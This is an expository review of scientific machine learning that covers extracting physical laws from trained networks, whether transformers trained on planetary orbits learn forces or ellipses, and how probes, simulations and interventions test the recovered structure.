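If this week's temperature is 29 °C, the formula gives 28.98 °C for next week. The formula settles at 27.8 °C when run forward on its own and never produces an El Niño. A second forecaster found a long formula with squares, products, a sine and a cosine. Both formulas had a typical error of 0.27 °C, so we can't use these forecasts to choose between their accounts of the ocean.

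Panja and colleagues suggest that the sine and cosine in the longer formula reflect the oscillation of sea temperatures. But these are functions of past temperatures, not of time. They describe a nonlinear relationship between past temperatures and the forecast, and don't by themselves make the temperature rise and fall in a cycle.

### Reading forces from a graph network

Extracting a formula from a trained network splits the problem into smaller searches. If a system combines two unknown functions and each has a billion candidate formulas, a direct search may have to consider 10¹⁸ pairs. A network that learns the two functions in separate parts lets the researcher search for each formula separately, among two billion candidates in total.

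Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, did this with particles that attract or repel one another. They used a graph network, which treats each particle as a point and each pair as a link. One part of the network computes a message, a list of numbers, for every link. The network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and another part turns the total into an acceleration. The design resembles Newtonian mechanics, where the forces from other bodies add up to determine a body's acceleration, but it doesn't require the messages to be forces.

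They trained the network to predict accelerations and compared several versions. The standard version had 100 numbers in each message, and its loss was essentially just prediction error. Another added a penalty on the absolute size of the messages, which pushes unneeded numbers towards zero. A third had no such penalty but limited each message to two or three numbers, matching the number of spatial dimensions.

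To test whether the messages were forces, they took the most variable numbers in each message and measured how much of the variance in those numbers a linear combination of the true force components explained. The table shows this fraction, where 1 is a perfect match, and the error of the predicted accelerations on new simulations.

| Force | Match, standard | Match, penalty | Match, short messages | Error, standard | Error, penalty | Error, short messages |
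|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r, two dimensions | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.077 | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| 1/r, three dimensions | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.051 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| 1/r², two dimensions | 0.004 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1/r², three dimensions | 0.002 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Springs, two dimensions | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Springs, three dimensions | 0.036 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.11 | 0.090 | 0.11 |
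| Electric charges, two dimensions | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.947 | 49 | 52 | 50 |
| Electric charges, three dimensions | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.980 | 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The standard network's messages were almost unrelated to the forces, although it predicted about as well as the others. For the 1/r force, it predicted slightly better than the penalised network, whose messages matched the forces perfectly. Training only to predict did not produce readable structure here, but adding a term to the loss did in six of eight cases.

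The penalty failed for electric charges. In three dimensions, the penalised network had the lowest error of the three networks but the worst match. Another penalty that pushed the messages towards a standard random distribution gave intermediate matches and much larger errors. A loss term that favours simple messages therefore doesn't guarantee that the messages will be correct.

Short messages worked in every case, and that version also trained without a penalty on its messages. Cranmer and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours. Let m₁ and m₂ be the messages from two neighbours, f₁ and f₂ their forces, and φ the part that turns the total message into a force. Then, ignoring mass,

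φ(m₁ + m₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φ(m₁) + φ(m₂)

A smooth function that adds up in this way is linear. If the message has as many numbers as the force has components, the function is also reversible, so each message must be the true force in rotated or stretched coordinates. With 100 numbers, the function isn't reversible, and the messages can contain any amount of extra content that cancels out or that the next part doesn't use.

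The standard network predicted accelerations accurately, so a researcher could work out the total force on each particle from its outputs, but couldn't read the force between two particles from a message. The penalty mainly made the forces easier to locate, and didn't consistently make the predicted motion more accurate.

Symbolic regression on the messages then recovered many of the force laws. For springs in two dimensions, it gave approximately

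message = (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)·(1 − 1/r)

where Δx and Δy are the distances between two particles along each axis. The second factor is zero at r = 1, so the formula correctly describes a spring with a natural length of 1. The first factor mixes the two directions because the network chose its own coordinates. The extraction did not always succeed, particularly when the messages weren't compact.

In a further test without a known law, they predicted how much the density of matter around clumps of dark matter exceeds the average, which is a static problem rather than a forecast. They trained only on the less dense regions, then tested on the densest. The network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the error of the formula extracted from it rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. Anyone choosing between them by error within the training range would have picked the network, although the formula predicted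 much better outside that range.

### Newton's law from planetary positions

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied a similar method to the solar system. They used 30 years of half-hourly positions and velocities for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). These came from NASA's Horizons system, which calculates positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations. The data were therefore much cleaner than raw telescope measurements and already followed the law the researchers hoped to find.

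They built a good deal of physics into the network:

- Every pair of bodies interacts, and the interaction depends on their relative position, not on where they are in space.
- The forces that two bodies exert on each other are equal and opposite (Newton's third law).
- The forces on a body add up, and its acceleration is their sum divided by a number attached to that body (Newton's second law).

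They also rotated the whole solar system at random during training so the network would learn that no direction is special. The network had to learn a number for each body that served as its mass, as well as how the force depends on distance and mass. Doubling all the masses and all the forces would leave the motion unchanged, so they fixed the Sun's mass at 1.

The network was trained to minimize the error in its predicted accelerations. PySR then fitted formulas to 500 examples of the forces the network had computed, and the best formula was Newton's law of gravitation. Refitting the masses with this formula gave values close to the true ones, and the formula simulated the orbits far more accurately than the network did.

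Training on prediction alone succeeded here, but only in combination with a very restrictive form. Lemos and colleagues say that nobody can discover a theory without some such assumptions. Their force has three components, like the short messages that worked in all eight earlier simulations. Together, the two studies suggest that a correct restriction on the form can remove the need for an explanation term in the loss.

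Extracting a formula can improve on the network's accuracy because the network makes small, irregular errors that a short formula can't reproduce. Fitting the formula smooths these out, but it would keep any error that happens to have a simple form.

### Unmeasured states and known symmetries

Structure less specific than Newton's laws can also help. *Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Neural ODEs for Interpretable Learning and Symbolic Discovery* (Liu, Bacsa and colleagues, 2025) considers machines whose sensors measure only acceleration. SINDy normally needs displacement and velocity as well.

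They used a neural ODE with two latent variables. The second is the rate of change of the first, and its own rate of change is the measured acceleration, so the two have to behave like displacement and velocity. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, represents the unknown part. Users can compare these curves with familiar functions, such as x³, and replace them with formulas.

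The table gives mean squared errors for a simulated oscillator whose spring force includes a cubic term. The models trained on 20 seconds of acceleration data, and the test covered the next 40 seconds.

| Model | Acceleration | Displacement | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE with free latent variables | 0.032 | 1.00 | 6.06 |
| Neural ODE with second-order dynamics but a free readout | 0.015 | 1.01 | 9.46 |
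| Structured neural ODE, ordinary network | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 0.00045 |
| Structured neural ODE, Kolmogorov–Arnold network | 0.00003 | 0.00028 | 0.00001 |
| Numerical integration followed by SINDy | 0.0034 | 0.0027 | 0.0011 |

The first two models predicted acceleration reasonably well, but their latent variables were not displacement and velocity. Imposing the right relation between the variables corrected this, even with an ordinary network, and also improved the predictions. The imposed relation helped here, rather than causing distortion as in the pendulum example, because it is true by definition.

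The SINDy baseline's acceleration error rose to 0.030 when the measurements had random errors of 0.01. The Kolmogorov–Arnold model's acceleration error was still only 0.00006 with random measurement errors of 0.005.

The full model correctly identified the cubic term, but Liu and colleagues had fixed the linear stiffness and damping terms in advance, so the model recovered only the nonlinear part of the equation.

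They also tried vibration data from an F-16 aircraft, training on 2.5 seconds and predicting the next ten. Their model's error was 0.002, compared with about 0.5 for the next best, and SINDy's equation diverged. To get a formula, they added a third latent variable to represent hysteresis, the dependence of a joint's response on its past movement. SINDy had no such variable, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of the right latent state than of how well the two methods search for formulas. The resulting equation agreed with an earlier study of the aircraft, but the true equation is unknown.

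Gonzalez examined a weaker kind of prior knowledge, the symmetry of an unknown force. The method assumes an equation of the form

d²x/dt² + f₁(velocity) + f₂(position) = external force

and uses a separate network for each unknown function. Since f₁ depends only on velocity and f₂ only on position, the data can determine both, apart from a constant that could belong to either. Setting f₂(0) = 0 removes that ambiguity. If the researcher believes that a force reverses when its input changes sign, a penalty on f(z) + f(−z) builds this in.

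One test used a chaotic oscillator with a cubic spring. With random noise equal to 10 per cent of the external force's variation, the true equation would have an expected squared error of about 0.00125. The unconstrained networks had a lower error, about 0.0011, which suggests that they had fitted some of the noise. Their curve for the spring force also had small false wiggles. When Gonzalez repeated the training 100 times on the same data, the same wiggles appeared every time, so they probably came from noise in the data rather than from randomness in training.

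With the symmetry penalty, the total loss was about 0.0012, closer to what the true equation would give. Gonzalez found that adding prior knowledge consistently improved the results, whether networks, SINDy or symbolic regression represented the unknown functions. But Gonzalez chose the symmetry after looking at the curves that the unconstrained networks had learned, and chose the equation already knowing the answer. For real systems, Gonzalez proposes repeating the fit with different starting states and external forces. If the curves change, the assumed equation is wrong. The pendulum fitted with a cubic would fail this test once the swings became large enough.

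### Short equations and mechanisms

Even a correct formula may not explain anything. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) reviewed 16 works on finding equations. All tied interpretability to sparsity, meaning short expressions made of familiar functions, and only two also required the terms to have a physical meaning. Rowan and Doostan argue that sparsity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientist to understand an equation.

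One of their examples is a beam that bends by an amount u under a force F:

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as a stiffening that appears when the beam bends a long way, because she already knows how beams behave. If F were instead the hours a student spends on revision and u her test result, the equation would be just as short, but nobody could say what mechanism either term represents.

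Their second example is an equation for a substance carried by a fluid. Three of its terms describe diffusion, chemical reaction and transport by the flow. The fourth multiplies the concentration by the size of its gradient, and has no known meaning. A sparse regression could find all four terms and predict new data well without explaining the fourth. By contrast, engineers understand what a formula for the energy stored in a stretched material represents, even if it fills a line with logarithms and exponentials.

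Rowan and Doostan therefore call a learned model interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills in an empirical part of a model derived this way. They accept the awkward consequence that a newly discovered basic principle isn't interpretable when it first appears. Kepler published short, accurate laws of planetary motion without knowing why they held, and Newton derived them about 70 years later.

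They still see a use for sparse equations. A derivation from physical principles might one day produce a short equation, as Newton's did, but it is very unlikely to produce the weights of a neural network. A sparse equation could therefore still be explained later. More immediately, Jacobson and colleagues suggest treating the terms of a learned equation as hypotheses to test with new simulations or experiments.

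The distinction between sparsity and mechanism is convincing, and it applies equally to fitted and extracted formulas. Lemos and colleagues could interpret their formula at once because the network already contained forces and masses, and because Newton's law was familiar. But an equation whose terms match a known mechanism isn't necessarily true. For example, both terms in the cubic equation for the pendulum have a standard meaning in mechanics as parts of a spring that weakens when it stretches, even though the pendulum has no spring.

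## Planetary motion: which constraints make a transformer learn forces

Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network that already contained his laws of motion. Other researchers have since trained transformers on planetary orbits without building in those laws. Planetary motion is suited to testing what a network has learned because it has two good descriptions. Kepler's laws describe each orbit as an ellipse and give the planet's position on it, while Newton's law of gravitation gives the force that produces the ellipse. A network that forecasts positions well could have learned either description, or neither.

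### Near-perfect forecasts

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets that don't attract one another. They recorded positions either every week or every six months, which gave 20 billion tokens, the units a transformer takes in and predicts. Each token places a coordinate between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, Earth's distance from the Sun) in one of 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from all the earlier ones.

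On new solar systems, the transformer's R² was above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets usually move little between observations, so repeating the last position would already account for about 99.8 per cent of the variation within an orbit. However, the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and still about 1,000 times smaller for forecasts 100 steps ahead.

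### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples. Someone who knows Newtonian mechanics would expect a new physical quantity to depend on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state. A network that has learned the mechanics should generalise the same way.

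They call their test an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read anything from the network's activations. It works as follows:

1. Make 100 small datasets. Each contains 100 labelled points from different orbits, and the label is a randomly chosen linear function of the state.
2. Make 100 copies of the trained transformer and fine-tune each one (train it further) on a different dataset.
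3. Give all the copies the same new orbits and record their outputs.
4. For each pair of new inputs, measure how similar the outputs are across the copies.
5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state instead of the positions.
6. Check whether the pairs that are similar for the oracle are also similar for the transformer.

The similarity of two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is

−average of ( m(xᵢ) − m(xⱼ) )²

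where m is a fine-tuned copy and the average runs over all 100 copies. If two inputs have the same state, any function of the state gives them the same output, so their similarity should be zero, the highest possible value.

The transformer did badly. It often gave similar outputs for orbits with very different states, and different outputs for orbits with very similar states.

One possible objection is that the oracle receives the masses and the transformer doesn't. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so no network could infer it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals both masses, and fine-tuned it on two labelled points from each orbit they tested. The result was still poor, which largely answers the objection.

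### A different force law in each sample

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the original transformer to predict forces. They gave it the force at 1 per cent of the positions of the eight planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Unknown masses can't explain this failure, because the researchers had rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1.

To look for a law, they fine-tuned the transformer on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used PySR to fit formulas to its predictions. They did this for five samples of the predictions and got five different formulas, including

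F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

where m₁ is one of the two masses and r is the distance. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all. When an oracle predicted each force from the two most similar labelled states, PySR found the correct law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the transformer failed to learn the true law, because PySR returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple pattern. In that case, the formula is likely to change from sample to sample.

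Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello suggest that training a network to predict the next move teaches it the differences between boards that matter for that move, but does not push it to learn the others. The networks they trained this way almost always chose a legal move. When they fine-tuned such a network to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

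Learning to predict moves still helped with other tasks. After fine-tuning, a transformer pretrained on moves correctly judged which player had more pieces 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from random weights.

### Coordinates cut into 7,000 bins

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the bins. The transformer represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers that start out random, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

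Liu and colleagues fitted a linear function to predict each bin's coordinate from these lists in the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had trained. The best fit had an R² of about 0.86, or a typical error of about 11 AU, more than twice Jupiter's distance from the Sun. On this map, a circular orbit becomes a fuzzy cloud. They argue that a network without an accurate map can't compute distances, let alone forces.

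This argument is too strong, because the transformer forecasts positions very accurately and so must represent them accurately in some form. Liu and colleagues accept that the map could be nonlinear. But a poor linear map could still make a simple rule about distance harder to learn.

In simulations with sine waves, they found that the map's error depended on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

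1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes the positions less precise.

The bins also hide the effect of the force. At Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, gravity moves a planet in one week about 0.0145 AU, or about one bin width, from where it would be if it had continued the previous week's motion in a straight line. At Jupiter's distance, the shift is about 1/27 of a bin. With weekly data, a network therefore has to combine many positions to detect the force on most planets.

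Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, which Vafa and colleagues had tried and found to work less well. Continuous coordinates seem to have done worse because small errors build up when the network forecasts from its own outputs, until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely prevented this. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than the best choice of bins, whatever the amount of data.

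### Two past positions or a hundred

Continuous coordinates alone did not make the network learn forces. Liu and colleagues then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. Newton's laws suggest that two should be enough. For a short time step Δt, they give

r(t+Δt) ≈ 2·r(t) − r(t−Δt) + a·Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the latest motion in a straight line, and the last term corrects for gravity. All the stars in these simulations had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position.

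The time step was 0.2, in units where a planet at distance 1 on a circular orbit has speed 1. In one step, gravity shifts the planet from where it would be at constant velocity, as extrapolated from its last two positions, by about 0.04 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 2. A network that receives only two positions has to learn how this shift varies with position, which amounts to learning the force law. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

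Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on the networks' activations to see which method the networks used. Some probes predicted the strength and direction of the force. Others predicted the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. This vector points to the planet's closest approach to the star, and its length shows how elongated the orbit is. The table gives the approximate R² from the best layer.

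| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Forecast error | Higher | Lower |

Between these two lengths, the force became steadily harder to read and the ellipse easier.

The forecast errors matter most for Barić and Horvatić's claim, because a researcher who chose the context length by forecast error would choose 100 positions and get a network that represents the shape of the orbit better than the force. So even with simulated data from a simple law, the better forecaster can be further from the governing equation.

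Liu and colleagues attribute the long context's advantage to noise, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to it than a force calculated from two. Some of that noise may be the noise they added to the training positions. At their best noise level, 0.1, a straight line through two positions would miss the next one by about 0.22 in each coordinate, more than five times the correction for gravity at distance 1. The long context might have a smaller advantage if the network trained on exact positions.

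### A general constraint chosen with Newton in mind

The result also partly supports training for prediction. The network given two past positions was trained only on forecast error, with no force labels and no reward for being readable. Its context limit would suit any system whose next state depends only on its recent past, and doesn't specify gravity or an inverse-square law. The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* concludes that such assumptions need not contain much knowledge of the law, but that "without them, it is impossible to learn".

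A restriction on the model's form made the forces readable without an explanation term, as the short messages did in Cranmer and colleagues' graph network. But no one would have found this restriction by looking at forecast error. Liu and colleagues limited the context to two positions because they knew that Newton's second law is second-order, so position and velocity determine what happens next. A researcher studying an unfamiliar system could try several context lengths, but would have no known force to use in judging which was right.

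Two positions were also enough for Liu and colleagues only because every star in their data had the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of the Sun, so the same two positions could lead to different next positions. A network would need at least three positions to estimate the acceleration and, from that, the star's mass. Liu and colleagues also used a single time interval and one planet per system. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that a shorter context would have helped Vafa and colleagues' transformer.

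Vafa and colleagues tested how a network generalises after further training, while Liu and colleagues tested what a linear function can read from a network's activations. A linear function may be able to read forces from the activations even if the network does not use them when it learns a new task. It would help to fine-tune the two-position network on forces and see whether PySR then finds the inverse-square law.

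Both tests also require the researcher to know what to look for, so neither would identify an unknown law by itself. Vafa and colleagues had to specify the Newtonian state, and Liu and colleagues had to choose forces and ellipse parameters as targets.

### Adding physical quantities to the training loss

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained nearly the same transformer as Vafa and colleagues, with 7,000 bins and a long context, on 100,000 systems of one star and one planet. They compared versions with and without an explanation term, an extra term in the loss that rewarded the network for making a physical quantity readable from its activations. All versions forecast by predicting the next token.

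Afterwards, they fine-tuned each network on 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces. A cosine of 1 means the directions match, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Extra quantity in the loss | Forecast error (AU², mean of three runs) | Cosine for force direction (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Force | 4.88 | 0.28 |
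| Angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Training on forces did not reliably improve the forecasts, and it didn't make forces easier to learn later. This suggests that a correct target isn't enough to make an explanation term helpful. But the errors varied widely between runs, so the experiment doesn't show that force labels do harm.

The result for angular momentum is more convincing, though one very bad run without the extra term inflates the improvement in the mean. In all five runs, the version with the term forecast better than the one without it, and the median error fell from 0.18 to 0.13. But force learning didn't improve. The average cosine over the same runs was 0.29 with or without the term.

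Angular momentum stays constant along an orbit and helps to determine its shape. The angular momentum term that improved the forecasts therefore gave the network information about the whole orbit, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that long-context networks represent ellipses. But Christou and colleagues also tried a control quantity that isn't constant. Angular momentum gave better forecasts than the control in only three of the five runs, so its constancy may not be why it helped.

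They also found that forecasts could improve a lot without the acceleration becoming easier to read from the networks' activations. In networks that used positions relative to the star, adding a component that computes the distances and relative motion between bodies cut the forecast error from 0.20 to 0.06. Linear functions trained to read the acceleration from the activations had an error of 0.99 both with and without the component, while always predicting zero acceleration gives an error of 1.

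Liu and colleagues could read most of the variation in force even from their long-context network. The difference may be because all their stars had the same mass, so position alone determined the force. Christou and colleagues did not test continuous coordinates or a context of two positions, so their results don't contradict the claim about short contexts.

*JEPA-Anything* (2026) provides another sign that prediction can lead to Kepler's description. It describes a predictive model trained on simulated positions and velocities without physical labels. In one run, the frequencies of the model's latent variables scaled inversely with the size of the orbit raised to the power 1.4991, close to the 1.5 in Kepler's third law. But any model that forecasts orbits accurately has to reproduce how often they repeat, so this match is weak evidence about whether the model also computes forces.

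### When ellipses and forces give different forecasts

Learning ellipses may not count as a failure. In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), Liu argues that several models of the world can work equally well when the only task is to predict planetary orbits. People can predict where a ball will land by continuing its curve, without solving Newton's equations. On this view, the transformer learned Kepler's laws instead of Newton's.

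The experiments don't quite establish this for the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained. Liu and colleagues examined only how that transformer represented the bins, and found the ellipse parameters in their own networks, which they trained on continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues did not test their transformer for ellipses.

Newton's description may also not have been the right standard for their data. Their program computed the positions by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. The equation follows from Newton's laws, but solving it does not require calculating a force at each step. A network that learned ellipses would therefore have been close to the calculation that produced its training data. Liu and colleagues' program, by contrast, did calculate the force at each step.

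These datasets include orbits of many sizes and shapes, so they contain much more information about the force than the single circular orbit discussed earlier. But they don't determine how a network calculates its forecast, because continuing an ellipse and adding up the effects of a force give the same positions.

The two methods would give different forecasts if something disturbed the orbit, such as a passing star or a spacecraft's engine. A network that calculates forces could add the new force to the old one, but an ellipse fitted to the earlier positions would no longer apply. Liu suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where continuing a simple curve fails. He also suggests limiting some parts of a transformer to recent positions, while others keep the long history that helps its forecasts.

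Liu and colleagues expect that networks that learn forces will predict better in unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation. They trained and tested their two-position network on undisturbed orbits, where fitting an ellipse also gives the right answer.

Christou and colleagues added a second planet that exerted no force, so the first planet's true orbit stayed the same. For a transformer using positions relative to the star, the error in the first planet's forecast rose from 0.66 to 5.04 AU², close to the 5.08 AU² error from assuming that the planet stood still.

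This test is hard because the transformer had trained only on systems with one planet. Its forecasts became accurate again when Christou and colleagues ran it separately on each star-planet pair. But separating the planets supplied the information that they do not affect each other.

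## Testing whether the recovered structure is true

The researchers who trained networks on planetary orbits could check them against Newton's law because they already knew it. Someone who recovers links or an equation from recordings of a river, a machine or a brain has no known law to compare the result with. She can run several kinds of test, but a false structure can pass any one of them.

### Simulations with a known answer

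The easiest test is to run the method on simulated data, where the true rule is known. The researcher simulates a process as similar as possible to the real one, with the same recording length, sampling interval, noise, gaps and unmeasured variables. She then applies her whole procedure, including the choice of settings, and compares the result with the rule she simulated.

A test should score sources, lags, signs and sizes separately. Suppose the true effect of x on y is −0.4 after three steps. A method that reports −0.4 after two steps gets only the lag wrong. One that reports +0.4 after three steps would lead an engineer to push x in the wrong direction, and one that reports −0.1 after three steps would lead her to expect a quarter of the real effect. A score that counts only correct sources would give all three methods full marks.

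Some of the simulations should leave the link out, to show how often the method finds one anyway. For example, two unconnected series might each equal 0.9 times their own last value plus noise. Over 200 steps, the correlation between them has a standard deviation of about 0.22, compared with 0.07 for series without memory. A threshold of 0.14 would give false alarms about 5 per cent of the time for series without memory, but about half the time for these.

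Success on simulated data shows that the method can find this kind of structure in this kind of data, but not that the real process has such a structure. A method can also do well because the simulator shares its assumptions, as most of the DCIts test problems did, so at least one simulator should have a different form from the one the method assumes.

### Repeated training runs

Neural networks start training from random weights, so repeating the training shows whether the result depends on the starting weights. The DCIts stability filter uses five runs. But if every run uses the same data, model and training method, the results can all be wrong in the same way.

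Suppose an unrecorded variable z takes a new random value with variance 1 at each step and drives both recorded series:

x(t) = z(t−1) + noise

y(t) = z(t−2) + noise

The two noises are independent, each with variance 0.25. Nothing that happens to x affects y, but x responds to z one step earlier, so it helps to forecast y. If the model is y(t) ≈ w·x(t−1), the squared error is lowest at w = 1/1.25 = 0.8. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 halves the distance to 0.8 at every step:

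| Starting value of w | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.744 | 0.798 |
| 0 | 0.775 | 0.799 |
| 2 | 0.838 | 0.801 |

The runs all give an effect of almost exactly 0.8, but the true effect is zero. Comparing fits to separate samples wouldn't reveal the error either, because each new recording of 10,000 steps would give an estimate within about 0.01 of 0.8.

Neural networks can share errors in the same way. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) used the Duffing system, an oscillator with two resting points, each with a basin of starting states that lead to it. They trained three kinds of flexible model 50 times each on trajectories from one basin, and all three kinds failed to generalise to the other.

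Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement, because if two runs give opposite signs for the same link, at least one is wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence when the runs also differ in architecture, window length and inputs, although none of these changes would reveal z.

### Interventions on the process

An experiment on the process itself would expose the false link. If someone holds x at 2, the model forecasts 1.6 for y, but y continues to average zero. This is strong evidence against the link if the forecast is precise enough for an average of zero to contradict it. A false link could still pass the test if the intervention affected y by another route, as when a heater meant to warm one part of a machine also warms the part next to it.

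Experimenters can also intervene in a simulator and check whether a forecaster responds as it should. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this with nine pretrained foundation models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3. They simulated thirteen laws, such as a linear trend, an oscillation and a brief pulse. A dynamical parameter is a number in a law that shapes the series, such as the slope of the trend or the frequency of the oscillation.

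The test used matched histories, which are pairs of simulated series with the same random noise, starting conditions and other settings but different values of one parameter. Since only that parameter differs, the difference between the two simulated futures is the change a forecaster should predict. Most of the models received 256 past values and forecast the next 16.

To score a model, Yang and colleagues took the change in its forecast and the true change, and subtracted each one's average over the forecast period. They then computed

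response = Σ (forecast change × true change) / Σ (true change)²

Suppose a steeper slope should raise four future values by 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. If the model's forecast rises by 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65, the response is 0.5. If it rises by 1.15 at every step, the response is zero, because the forecast has moved up without becoming steeper. A negative response means the forecast tilts the wrong way. They then divided the response by that of an ideal forecaster who knew the law and its other settings, because noise can make even the best possible response smaller than the true change.

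Yang and colleagues also measured accessibility, which is how well a linear probe can read the parameter from the model's activations. They divided the correlation between the probe's estimates and the true values by the correlation an ideal observer would achieve. A score near 1 means the probe estimates the parameter about as well as is possible from the history.

### Readable parameters and wrong responses

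The main comparison covers 63 combinations of nine models and the seven single-parameter laws for which both measures were reliable. Accessibility was above 0.95 in 42 combinations, but the median response across all 63 was only 0.46. Of the 42, 20 had a response below 0.5, and in five of those 20 the forecast moved in the wrong direction.

The contrast was clearest for the slope of a linear trend:

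| Model | Accessibility of the slope | Response to a change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| TTM-R2 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 |

Timer-XL's forecast tilts further downwards when the history rises more steeply, even though a probe can recover the slope almost perfectly. The probe result alone could therefore suggest, wrongly, that the model had learned to continue trends. A classifier reading the activations of the three models with negative responses recognised between 87 and 96 per cent of trends, so the models had not misclassified the trend as another pattern. Even without an intervention, their forecasts tended to turn back against the trend.

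TimesFM 3 shows the opposite problem, that a probe can miss a parameter the model uses. When the slope is steep enough, the model fits a straight line to the history, subtracts it before the data reach the transformer, then extends the line and adds it back to the forecast. The forecast responds correctly to the slope, but a probe of the transformer detects little of it. When Yang and colleagues turned off this step, the slope's accessibility rose to more than 0.99.

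The model forecast better than a simple baseline chosen for each law in 49 of the 63 combinations, but five of those 49 still had negative responses.

Next, Yang and colleagues tested whether the models could produce the right response at all. For each history, they calculated a small change to the activations that should produce the correct change in the forecast, then applied it without changing the rest of the network. With these edits, the median response was 1.00. But the edits were almost at right angles to the changes that the altered histories caused in the activations.

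That angle is weaker evidence than it seems. Chronos-2 has 768 activations at each position and forecasts 16 values, so small changes in at least 752 independent directions there have almost no effect on the forecast. Even a random change would lie mostly in those directions. By the same approximation, the changes caused by the altered histories would produce a median response of only 0.28, which is more informative than the angle.

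A successful edit doesn't show that the network has a mechanism for slope. When Yang and colleagues aimed the edits at the correct response for a different history, the edits were just as easy to summarise with a few shared directions in 51 of the 63 combinations. They also say they use "causal" only to refer to the effect of editing the model, not to causes in the process.

They repeated the test by adding artificial trends and waves to real data. The combined response to the strongest added trend was −0.62 on hourly readings from an electrical transformer, 0.89 on electricity consumption and 0.71 on weather data, so a result on one dataset may not hold on another. A negative value is also harder to interpret with real data, because the original series might give a good forecaster reason to expect the trend to end.

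These results are evidence against reading dynamics from activations alone. They are less of a problem for DCIts, whose coefficients produce the forecast directly. But when those coefficients change with the input, as they can for the rule 2·x₁·x₂, they don't always give the response either. Comparing matched histories would reveal the mismatch.

### Starting states and regimes absent from training

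If a model has found the governing equation, it should work under conditions that were not in its training data. The researcher can withhold data from some starting states, or from some values of a control parameter (a setting, such as temperature, that stays fixed during each recording). She then runs the model under those conditions and compares its behaviour with the withheld data.

The new conditions must be ones where rival explanations predict different results. The cubic equation fitted to a pendulum's small swings is only about 3 per cent off at 1.5 radians, so a test there could easily miss that the equation fails at 3 radians.

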